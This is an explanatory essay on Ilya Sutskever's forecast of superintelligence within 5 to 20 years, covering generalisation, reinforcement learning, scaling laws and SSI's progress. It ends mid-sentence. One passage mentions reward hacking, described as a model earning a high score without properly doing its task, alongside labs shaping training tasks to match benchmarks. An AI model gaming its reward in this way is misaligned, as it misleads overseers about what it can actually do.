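# Superintelligence in 5 to 20 years: the forecast, and whether reliable generalisation is the bottleneck

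## The forecast and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever when to expect a system that can learn as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever replied, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years. Counting from the interview, that is late 2030 to late 2045.

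In 2012 Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the present wave of AI. He then helped to found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and left it in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). By late July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion and had a valuation of $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), but it had not released a notable model or research paper. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's statement that a first model was days away, along with many rumours about what it could do. Sutskever's unusual record gives his forecast some weight, but SSI depends on investors who believe that AI needs a new method and that SSI can find it.

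Sutskever attached no probability to the range and named no test for whether the system had arrived. Earlier in the same conversation he allowed that timelines might be long. He also predicted that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out", but qualified this on X three days later. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports him saying that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The missing thing is the human-like learner, so the forecast depends heavily on what he means by one.

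### What Sutskever means by superintelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence describe what a system can do at the time it is tested. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Their definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

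Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, and its definition is less settled. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated individual as its standard and rejects the combined knowledge of all such individuals.

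Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people. He says it arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as the chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. He argued that a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning. He has in mind "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who knows rather little and whom an employer could send off to become a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Patel described this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than a finished mind that already knows how.

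A system can meet Sutskever's definition of superintelligence and fail OpenAI's, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital takes on a learner of the kind Sutskever describes. On its first morning it knows less pharmacology than a second-year student. It already meets his definition but fails OpenAI's, because it can't yet do most jobs. Six months later it is the best diagnostician in the building, and when the hospital moves it to the legal department, it learns that work just as well. Now suppose the hospital replaces it with a system that outperforms the staff of every department but stopped learning when its training ended. This system meets OpenAI's definition but not Sutskever's, because when the hospital buys a new type of scanner, the staff learn to read its images within weeks and the system doesn't.

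Genewein and colleagues note that one should compare an ideal learning algorithm with another learning algorithm, meaning a network design together with its training procedure, and not with a trained model. Sutskever's forecast is about the learning algorithm, while most published test scores measure trained models. Scores can therefore rise a long way without bearing on his claim, which also makes the claim hard to refute. The results that Genewein and colleagues list for frontier AI include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results are remarkable, but they do not show how much training data went into them or whether the model could learn an unfamiliar trade.

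Patel suggested two ways a learner that merely equals humans could become superhuman. In one, the learner becomes good at AI research and improves its own algorithm. In the other, many copies learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they have learned, which human minds cannot do. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth likely once such learners were in wide use. He had a "strong intuition", however, that no single company's system would master every job. He expected specialists instead. One company's AI might become very good at litigation, for example, and competitors would not want to pay to repeat all that learning. He also remarked that a superintelligent AI could be narrow. A world of such specialists might fulfil his forecast even if no single system met the DeepMind definition. The range of 5 to 20 years also does not separate the year in which a machine first learns as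 well as a person from the year in which it becomes superhuman, and the two could be some way apart.

### How a current model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output. The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers feed the network vast amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the network assigns probabilities to what the next token will be. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help to predict text. *Inkling* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a recent model with 975 billion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images,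 audio and video.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines how its weights change. In the simple version Sutskever described, the model receives a problem and takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing until it proposes a solution. A "value function", which estimates partway through whether the attempt is going well, could let it learn sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. RL works most easily on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Developers must also choose which tasks the model will practise, whereas for pretraining they simply took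 all the data they could get.

Developers have been willing to spend so much on training largely because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Each time developers multiply these resources by a given factor, the error falls by a fairly predictable proportion, so equal improvements require larger and larger increases in resources. Sutskever pointed out that this gave companies a low-risk way to invest, because they knew that a larger version of the same recipe would be better. But the error is an average over text much like the training text, so the formula does not directly give the model's chance of success at any particular job.

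A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. According to Globes, when a user gives the model a document or an instruction, the model holds it in a temporary window that disappears with the conversation. Thinking longer about a hard problem does not change the weights either.

### What "generalises badly" can mean

Generalisation is doing well on cases that were not in the training data. A child who learns to add with apples and then adds coins correctly has generalised. This becomes harder under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a learner trained on and those it meets in use. Someone who learned to drive in a dry, flat town faces distribution shift on the first icy hill. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. Sutskever's example is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of lessons, though he granted that much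 of this ability may come from the good vision that evolution supplied. Continual learning is learning from experience after deployment and retaining what was learned, as when a new receptionist hears once in January that a client hates phone calls and still remembers it in June.

Sutskever's central complaint was that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He used that claim in at least three senses during the interview.

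Poor generalisation can mean that models need too much data. Sutskever said that a 15-year-old has met a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply. A person who took in 30,000 words a day for 15 years would have met about 160 million words. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens are roughly 200,000 times as much, although they include images and sound, which the person also had in abundance. Patel distinguished this need for data from the difficulty of teaching a model. A mentor passes on a way of working by showing a junior researcher some code and thinking aloud, with no automatic score for each lesson.

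It can also mean that a skill does not transfer. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more. There is little reason to expect such preparation to make anyone a better programmer in general.

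Finally, it can mean that a model fails unpredictably on easy cases. Sutskever's example was a kind of coding session that users had in 2025. The user reports a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces another. When the user reports the new bug, the model brings back the old one. This is puzzling because the same model scores well on tests that most programmers would find very hard. Sutskever said "a lot hinges" on *reliable* generalisation, which here means performing well on unfamiliar cases without such lapses.

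These faults can occur separately. A spam filter that needed a billion messages to learn its job may be steady on ordinary mail, so an experiment that finds models slow to learn is weak evidence that they are unreliable. Likewise, a model that has become reliable at coding may still be a slow learner. The faults also differ in how much they would hold back progress. In mathematics and programming, data are easy to generate, so a developer can use a method that needs a great deal of them. Such a method becomes impractical only where experience is scarce, since nobody can supply, for example, a million examples of steering a company through a recession. Poor transfer makes each new skill a separate training project, though a rich enough company might still work through them one by one. Erratic failure affects even the skills that a model has practised, and a user who cannot tell which easy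 case will go wrong has to check them all.

### How to read the forecast

Forecasters often state a median. One person's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A survey's median is the middle answer, with half the answers earlier and half later, and it doesn't show how widely respondents disagree. A range adds information if it comes with a probability. An 80% range of 2030 to 2045, for instance, leaves a 20% chance that the event falls outside those years.

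A forecast can be scored if it states a probability. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who gave it a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Sutskever's "5 to 20" can't be scored this way because it has no stated probability. If he meant a 90% range with 5% on either side, he gave a 5% chance to there being no such learner by late 2045, and that outcome would count against his forecast. If he meant a 50% range with equal tails, he gave the same outcome a 25% chance, and it would hardly count as a mistake.

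Sutskever's range also leaves open how likely the early years are. If all the probability falls within the range and is spread evenly over the fifteen years, the chance of arrival by late 2035 is one third. But people often reason in proportions about growing technologies, which would give years 5 to 10 the same total probability as years 10 to 20. The chance by late 2035 would then be one half.

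Genewein and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty around a median forecast grows very fast when the quantities behind it compound. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or ten billion times over a decade. If it grew fourfold a year, the increase would be about a million times, which is ten thousand times smaller. A median may therefore be of little use to anyone who has to make a decision.

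The event being forecast also needs a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that definitions such as "matches or exceeds humans" don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results or what counts as success. The choice of definition can matter more than any evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that, in one survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Differences in framing shifted answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

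Sutskever's definition has the advantage of being built on learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that any such definition comes with a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. One could give the system and a group of new employees the same instruction and the same hours of practice in jobs new to both, and compare them after six months. But Sutskever did not specify which jobs, which employees, or how much help the developers could give. It is also unclear which date the forecast refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people put it to use. SSI does its research in private and has considered going straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, so outsiders might not learn that the forecast had come true until well after it did.

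## The argument that current training methods will stall

In conversation with Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever gave the parts of his argument out of order and never joined them up. Put in order, they come to five premises:

1. Models do very well on hard tests and yet fail at basic things, as when they alternate between two bugs in a coding session.
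2. Developers choose RL tasks with the tests in mind, so test scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere.
3. A model trained this way resembles the student with 10,000 hours of contest practice, which carries over poorly to other work.
4. More pretraining will not fix this. The supply of data is finite, and a hundred times more scale would make models different without transforming everything.
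5. People learn even recent skills, such as mathematics and coding, quickly and robustly. Evolution can't have prepared them for those skills, so people must have a better way of learning, and a machine could have it too.

He concludes that current methods will never produce a human-like learner, and that someone has to find the better way of learning first. This argument depends mostly on the premise about people. Without it, odd failures might be a flaw that every learning system shares, and there would be no reason to expect a fix.

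### Test scores and practice

Sutskever offered two explanations for the alternating bugs. The first, which he called more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded to notice simple things. The second concerns how companies choose "environments", which are RL tasks with a grader. From what Sutskever hears, every company has teams that build them. A team that wants good scores at the next release looks at the tests and builds environments that resemble them. The model then does well on the tests without becoming much better at the work they were meant to represent. Patel remarked that the real "reward hacking", a term that normally describes a model earning a high score without doing its task properly, was done by the researchers.

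Sutskever said that a biased choice of training tasks and poor generalisation could together explain the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. His explanation requires both, because preparing for a test does little harm if the preparation transfers. A pupil who practises for an arithmetic exam usually gets better at arithmetic. Sutskever's evidence was thin, consisting of an anecdote about coding sessions in 2025 and hearsay about other companies.

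Later testimony supports the part about tasks. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that more sellers of RL data than he expected have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue, and that many researchers consider much of the data they buy to be junk. The leading companies keep buying it because they still find it worthwhile. But Lambert also thinks the faults in these environments are clearly fixable. If bad tasks cause the odd failures, better tasks may fix them without a new principle of learning.

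Sutskever had already raised the problem of reliability in an earlier interview with Patel, in 2023, when he compared language models to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from reliable. Patel asked what would be to blame if the models disappointed economically. Sutskever named reliability, because users would have to double-check every answer, though he thought this unlikely to happen. By November 2025 he was trying to explain why the models' economic impact lagged so far behind their test scores.

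Sutskever's comparison of the two students is persuasive partly because of how he set it up. A student who does as well after 100 hours as another does after 10,000 must have some other advantage, which will probably help in a career too. That is a reason for employers not to judge people by contest results alone, but it doesn't show that the long practice failed to transfer. The first student may be a much better programmer after 10,000 hours than before. Testing this would require giving the same learner different amounts of practice. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours began, Sutskever answered only that such people have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

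A developer might also do without much transfer by training a model on nearly every task. If the economy consisted of 1,000 occupations with 500 distinct tasks each, and each task's environment cost $2,000 to build, covering all 500,000 tasks would cost $1 billion, which a large AI company could afford. The model would then seldom encounter an unfamiliar case. The approach would fail where work changes faster than developers can build environments, or where no one can write a grader. It is hard to score, for instance, whether software will still be easy to maintain in ten years. Sutskever objects that a good learner would not need such broad training, but he gave no reason why it could not produce a very useful product.

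### Why more scale would not be enough

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when everyone scaled up the same recipe. That recipe needs text, which is running out. In *Will scaling work?*, a sceptic calculates that if the scaling laws are extended far enough, developers have about 100,000 times less data than they need. More efficient algorithms, images and video, and repeated passes over the same text would all help, but they would not come close to making up the difference.

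Such a calculation matters less if a model can keep improving by other means, and companies have turned to RL, which generates data from the model's own attempts. Sutskever thought, based on what people posted online, that companies already spent more computing power on RL than on pretraining. A single attempt can be very long and teaches the model relatively little. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* argues that increasing RL enough to make a big difference is becoming prohibitively expensive. Sutskever was once interested in self-play, in which copies of a model compete, producing data from computing power alone. He now considers the traditional form too narrow because it mainly teaches negotiation, conflict and strategy. Some training still uses a related method, in which one model looks for mistakes in another's work.

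He said he did not believe a hundredfold increase would transform everything, but he offered little argument for this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold increase takes about two years, and one of those has now passed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis during that year, so his claim already looks doubtful, at least in mathematics.

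Sutskever had given a similar warning a year before the interview. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* cites a Reuters report that quoted him as saying "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", while unnamed sources described delays and disappointing results at the major AI companies. Progress continued, but largely through reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) raises the question of where the field would be if researchers had declared three years earlier that they needed nothing else. The same article collects the views of people who run or have run large AI projects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, extrapolated from rising capabilities and arrived at a date of 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that scaling made up only about half of the company's effort. John Schulman, another co-founder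 of OpenAI, thought it was hard to know what the field needs.

This history also makes "current methods" hard to define. If RL on long chains of reasoning counts as a new method, the industry has already changed its methods once since GPT-4 and could do so again without any visible break. Sutskever conceded that if someone finds a whole new way to train models, it becomes ambiguous whether to call that scaling or just a better use of resources.

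### What a value function would add

The one concrete improvement that Sutskever discussed at length was the value function, V(s), which gives the final score a model can expect from situation s. For example, a model might be trying to prove a theorem, with a grader that awards 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. At the start, V is 0.5. The model picks a line of attack that looks promising, and V rises to 0.6. A thousand steps later it reaches a dead end, and V drops to 0.1. Then it runs out of time and scores 0.

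In simple RL, every step of this attempt receives the same final 0, including any good ones. In a basic textbook method with a value function, each stretch of work instead receives credit equal to the change in V:

credit = V(after) − V(before)

The choice of approach gets +0.1, the thousand steps get −0.5 and the last stretch gets −0.1. These sum to −0.5, which is the final score minus the original expectation. Most of the penalty falls on the path to the dead end, and the model could begin learning from it as soon as V fell, without waiting for the final score. Over repeated attempts, V also falls for the situation just after the choice, so the penalty moves back to the choice itself. Sutskever wants the model to learn in this way not to start down that path in a similar situation.

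Sutskever thinks people do something like this all the time. A teenage driver immediately senses how badly the drive is going and corrects it without an examiner. He suspects that emotions provide part of that sense and that people evolved to have them. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, although hunger is a poor guide where food is abundant. The story of the man with brain damage is weak evidence that emotions help people to generalise, because it is a single case told from memory, it concerns making decisions more than learning, and the man still did well on tests.

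Patel raised a practical difficulty from the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An attempt can go in so many directions that a network may struggle to learn which halfway points are good, and a programmer often starts with a wrong idea and then recovers. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But the value function that judges these halfway points is usually a trained network too. It has to judge situations it has never seen, and if it generalises badly, it will give the learner bad feedback.

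Sutskever conceded that anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, "just more slowly". A company with enough computing power could therefore get the same learning without a value function. Sutskever did not present value functions as the missing principle.

### What human learning proves

To argue that a better principle exists, Sutskever separated old skills from recent ones. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given people a strong "prior", meaning built-in assumptions that leave less to learn. As an example, he believes that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. Coding is too recent for evolution to have supplied such a prior, so if people still learn it quickly and reliably, he argued, they may have "just better machine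 learning, period".

The inference is weaker than it looks, because a recent skill can draw on old abilities. Someone who learns to program already has language, a sense of cause and effect, and long practice at working out what other people want. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation, and tended to abandon versions that were too hard to learn, so coding may suit the human mind because humans made it. Sutskever himself gave a similar example, saying that emotions, which come mostly from our mammal ancestors, still guide people well in the modern world. He could answer that he is looking for exactly this kind of simple, general inheritance. Evolution would then have produced the better way of learning after all, and the question would be whether it is simple enough for a research team to find within a few years.

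How quickly people learn is also debatable. Most children are taught mathematics at school for a decade, and many leave unsure about fractions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. By that measure, children are not especially efficient learners. However, much of what a small child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

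Sutskever himself raised one doubt, that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that they needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. If brains compute far more than the usual comparisons assume, people may learn well partly because they have more computing power, and a machine might have to be much larger to match them. Sutskever acknowledged that this would make the task harder but still thought there was a principle to find.

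He would not describe the principle, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. He said the existence of people proves that a machine can learn this way. But that doesn't show how long the work will take, so the range of 5 to 20 years rests on private ideas that no outsider can check. His confidence is also hard to interpret. He described his taste in research as a search for beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain, and said that a belief formed this way sustains him when experiments contradict it. A researcher needs some of that stubbornness, since a failed experiment may only have a bug in it, but it also means he would sound equally confident if he were wrong.

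### What would count against the prediction

Sutskever does not expect progress to halt, although the word "stall" suggests it. Patel asked whether he meant that AI companies would earn no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever wasn't sure. He guessed that the companies would all come to look very similar, and that they could make "a stupendous revenue" but perhaps not profits, because each would have to work hard to stand out. He later clarified on X that improvement would continue, The Decoder reported. Higher revenue, better scores and newly proved theorems are therefore compatible with his prediction. He also gave no date for it. Patel spoke of "a couple more years" of the current approach, and Sutskever did not dispute the phrase.

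His definition of superintelligence suggests a test that could count heavily against him, which is to compare a model with new employees over six months in a job that nobody had in mind during training. The model would have to come from pretraining and RL alone, and its developers could not build environments for the job or retrain the model to do it. It should not matter whether the model keeps what it learns in written notes or elsewhere. If by the end the model did the work as well as the employees, made no more silly mistakes on easy cases, and could repeat this in several unrelated jobs, current methods would have produced the learner that he thinks they can't. If the developers first had to invent a new way to update the weights, he could fairly claim that they had changed the method.

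A smaller result would also weaken the argument. If RL on contest problems alone made a model much better at maintaining a large codebase, the comparison with the over-practised student would no longer hold.

### Others who think something is missing

Several well-known researchers and commentators shared Sutskever's doubts in 2025, but they disagreed about what was missing. Patel thought it was continual learning. In an essay that June, he argued that employees are valuable because they build up context and learn from small failures, and that users cannot coach a model in this way. He compared coaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt, with the teacher improving the written instructions after each one. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. Sutskever agreed that continual learning matters but treats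 generalisation as the more fundamental fault, because better memory might solve Patel's problem and still leave a model as erratic as before. Patel changed his mind in November 2026 and now expects much faster progress.

Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He complained, as Sutskever does, that RL extracts very little information from a long attempt. But he was warier than Sutskever of comparisons with living things. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so evolution must have built a great deal into its brain, and he regarded pretraining as a crude substitute for that evolution. He listed several gaps, including continual learning and computer use, and expected ordinary hard work to close them. That autumn he had found coding agents of little use on an unusual project, but by January 2026 he reported that agents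 were writing most of his code.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to language models altogether. In September 2025 he argued that they imitate what people write and have no goal in the world, so no outcome can show that their output was wrong. He wants agents that learn from their own experience from the start, with no separate training phase. He also observed that the standard training procedure finds a solution to the examples seen in training, but nothing in the procedure favours solutions that generalise well. Sutskever's diagnosis is similar, though he sees more merit in pretraining because it captures so much of what people do and think.

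LeCun also considers language models a dead end, in part because small errors build up over a long answer. He favours systems that learn, largely from video, to predict how the world will change. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to build them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has come closest to making Sutskever's standard measurable. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its built-in knowledge and experience. He proposes combining neural networks with a search over possible programs. During 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems while answering them.

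Lambert was still sceptical in October 2026, after another year of progress. He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at engineering large computer clusters, where progress is easy to measure in tokens per second or cost per answer. He also considers it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research for the current class of models in two or three years. But he thinks this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature", and he leaves open whether they will gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. He credits Sutskever with declaring an era of research early, since good ideas become more valuable once agents do the programming. His position is close to the hedged version of the stall claim, but it does not depend on human learning having some undiscovered principle behind it.

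### What SSI has done since

In November 2025 Sutskever argued that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. It had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but they had to spend heavily on serving customers and developing products. He added that important ideas had first been demonstrated with little computing power. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, each used at most 64.

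On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. NVIDIA (2026) said it made the deal after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research, which Sutskever called "worthy of scaling up". The companies did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment, but Verdict reports that Bloomberg put it at $5 billion. The deal fits Sutskever's earlier remark that a small computer is enough to prove an idea, though a large one helps to build the best system. He gave one clue to the content of the research in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, where he describes it as focused on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

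Nvidia's decision to invest means at least one well-informed outsider found the work promising. But Nvidia also won a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips, so it had a reason to invest even if the results were modest.

The rumours of August 2026 were more specific. The investor said a model was days away, and Globes reported claims by unnamed experts that SSI's model could update its weights while reading a document. That would be a form of continual learning, which outsiders could have tested if SSI had released the model. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that by 25 November SSI had released no model, product or paper. Eleven days earlier, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) had noted that SSI's updates page showed no posts since the Nvidia announcement.

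FutureSearch puts the chance of any public release or announcement from SSI before 2027 at 3%, down from 38% in August. Its forecast relies partly on Sutskever's comment that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. FutureSearch dates this comment to July 2026, but he made it in the November 2025 interview. It also gives a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing through the end of 2028, about two years before Sutskever's range begins.

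## What theory says about scale, unfamiliar cases and compounding errors

Sutskever has not published a theory of why current methods should fall short of a human-like learner. Other researchers have worked out formulas for how much a model gains from more computing power, how well it handles cases unlike its training data, and how small errors build up over a long task. These formulas bear on parts of Sutskever's argument, but each rests on assumptions that may not hold for today's models.

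### What more computing power buys

Researchers measure a model's prediction error by giving it text it has not trained on and recording the probability it assigns to each actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its error on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Researchers call the average error over all tokens the loss, or log-perplexity.

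A basic scaling law, in the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, relates the loss L to the computing power C used in training:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

L∞ is the error that remains however large the model, because text contains names, numbers and choices of wording that no reader could foresee. Any error above L∞ is reducible. The coefficient a sets the size of this reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as computing power grows.

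In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for computing power at about 0.054. At a rounded exponent of 0.05, 100 times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 21%, since 100^(−0.05) is about 0.79. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times (2^20) the computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a millionfold increase would take six years.

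The 2020 formula had no floor, so it treated the whole loss as reducible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that omitting the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. With an exponent of 0.1, the same hundredfold increase would remove 37% of the reducible error.

No one knows how far the curve extends, either. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the curve as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experiments give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas contradict each other at sizes far beyond those they tested. When training uses computing power efficiently, the amount of data it needs grows only slowly as computing power increases. Eventually the formula for computing power predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows, so at least one of the formulas must fail before that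 point.

### From prediction error to ability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the loss is the best guide to progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness it. If he is right, the scaling law describes how the main source of AI's intelligence improves with scale.

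But the loss is an average, and a few tokens can matter far more than the rest. Suppose one token in every thousand decides whether a proof is correct. A new model raises the probability of the right choice on those tokens from 50% to 99% and predicts everything else as well as before. Its loss falls by only 0.0007, although it now gets nearly all of the decisive tokens right. Another model could improve its loss a hundred times as much by getting better at guessing authors' wording.

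The loss that companies report is also measured before reinforcement learning (RL). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the RL stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, compares GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models therefore came from later stages of training.

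This partly supports Sutskever's argument. When he said that pretraining would stop delivering large gains, it had already delivered little at OpenAI for some time. But this also means that a forecaster who looked only at the loss would have missed reasoning models.

### How a better method changes the curve

The scaling law holds for one training method at a time. A better method can lower the coefficient a, which moves the whole curve down, or raise the exponent α, which makes the curve steeper. A method that gets the same results with a tenth of the computing power at every scale cuts the reducible error by 11% and leaves α unchanged.

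Some methods help more as the training run grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, the design helps as much as multiplying computing power by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the advantage grows smoothly between those sizes, the exponent relating reducible error to computing power rises from 0.05 to about 0.056, and a hundredfold increase in computing power removes 23% of the reducible error instead of 21%. Even a method that looks very good at large scale may therefore change the exponent only slightly.

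A much steeper curve might not be possible with the same data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast the loss falls as training data grow, using two properties of the language. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula had no adjustable parameters and closely matched the results of two kinds of network trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text.

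If that result holds for the largest models, a new network design would not make text prediction improve much faster with more text. Sutskever's learner would have to reach a much lower loss from the same amount of text, or learn from something other than predicting text. But the theory may cover only part of training. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that exponents predicted from language statistics match the early part of training, but that the loss later follows a different law. It also considers the possibility that exponents are fixed, in which case researchers should concentrate on the coefficients.

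OpenAI's recent models show how quickly a trend can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's figures. The loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

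This could be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Its author doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on rather little text. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI moved along its old curve or onto a better one.

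Broader measures of ability did not speed up in the same way. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. This is another reason a change in the loss need not produce a matching change in what a model can do.

### Why more of the same data may not help

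A scaling law describes text that is much like the training text. For unfamiliar cases the best-known result comes from *A theory of learning from different domains*, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It concerns a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and its central bound is:

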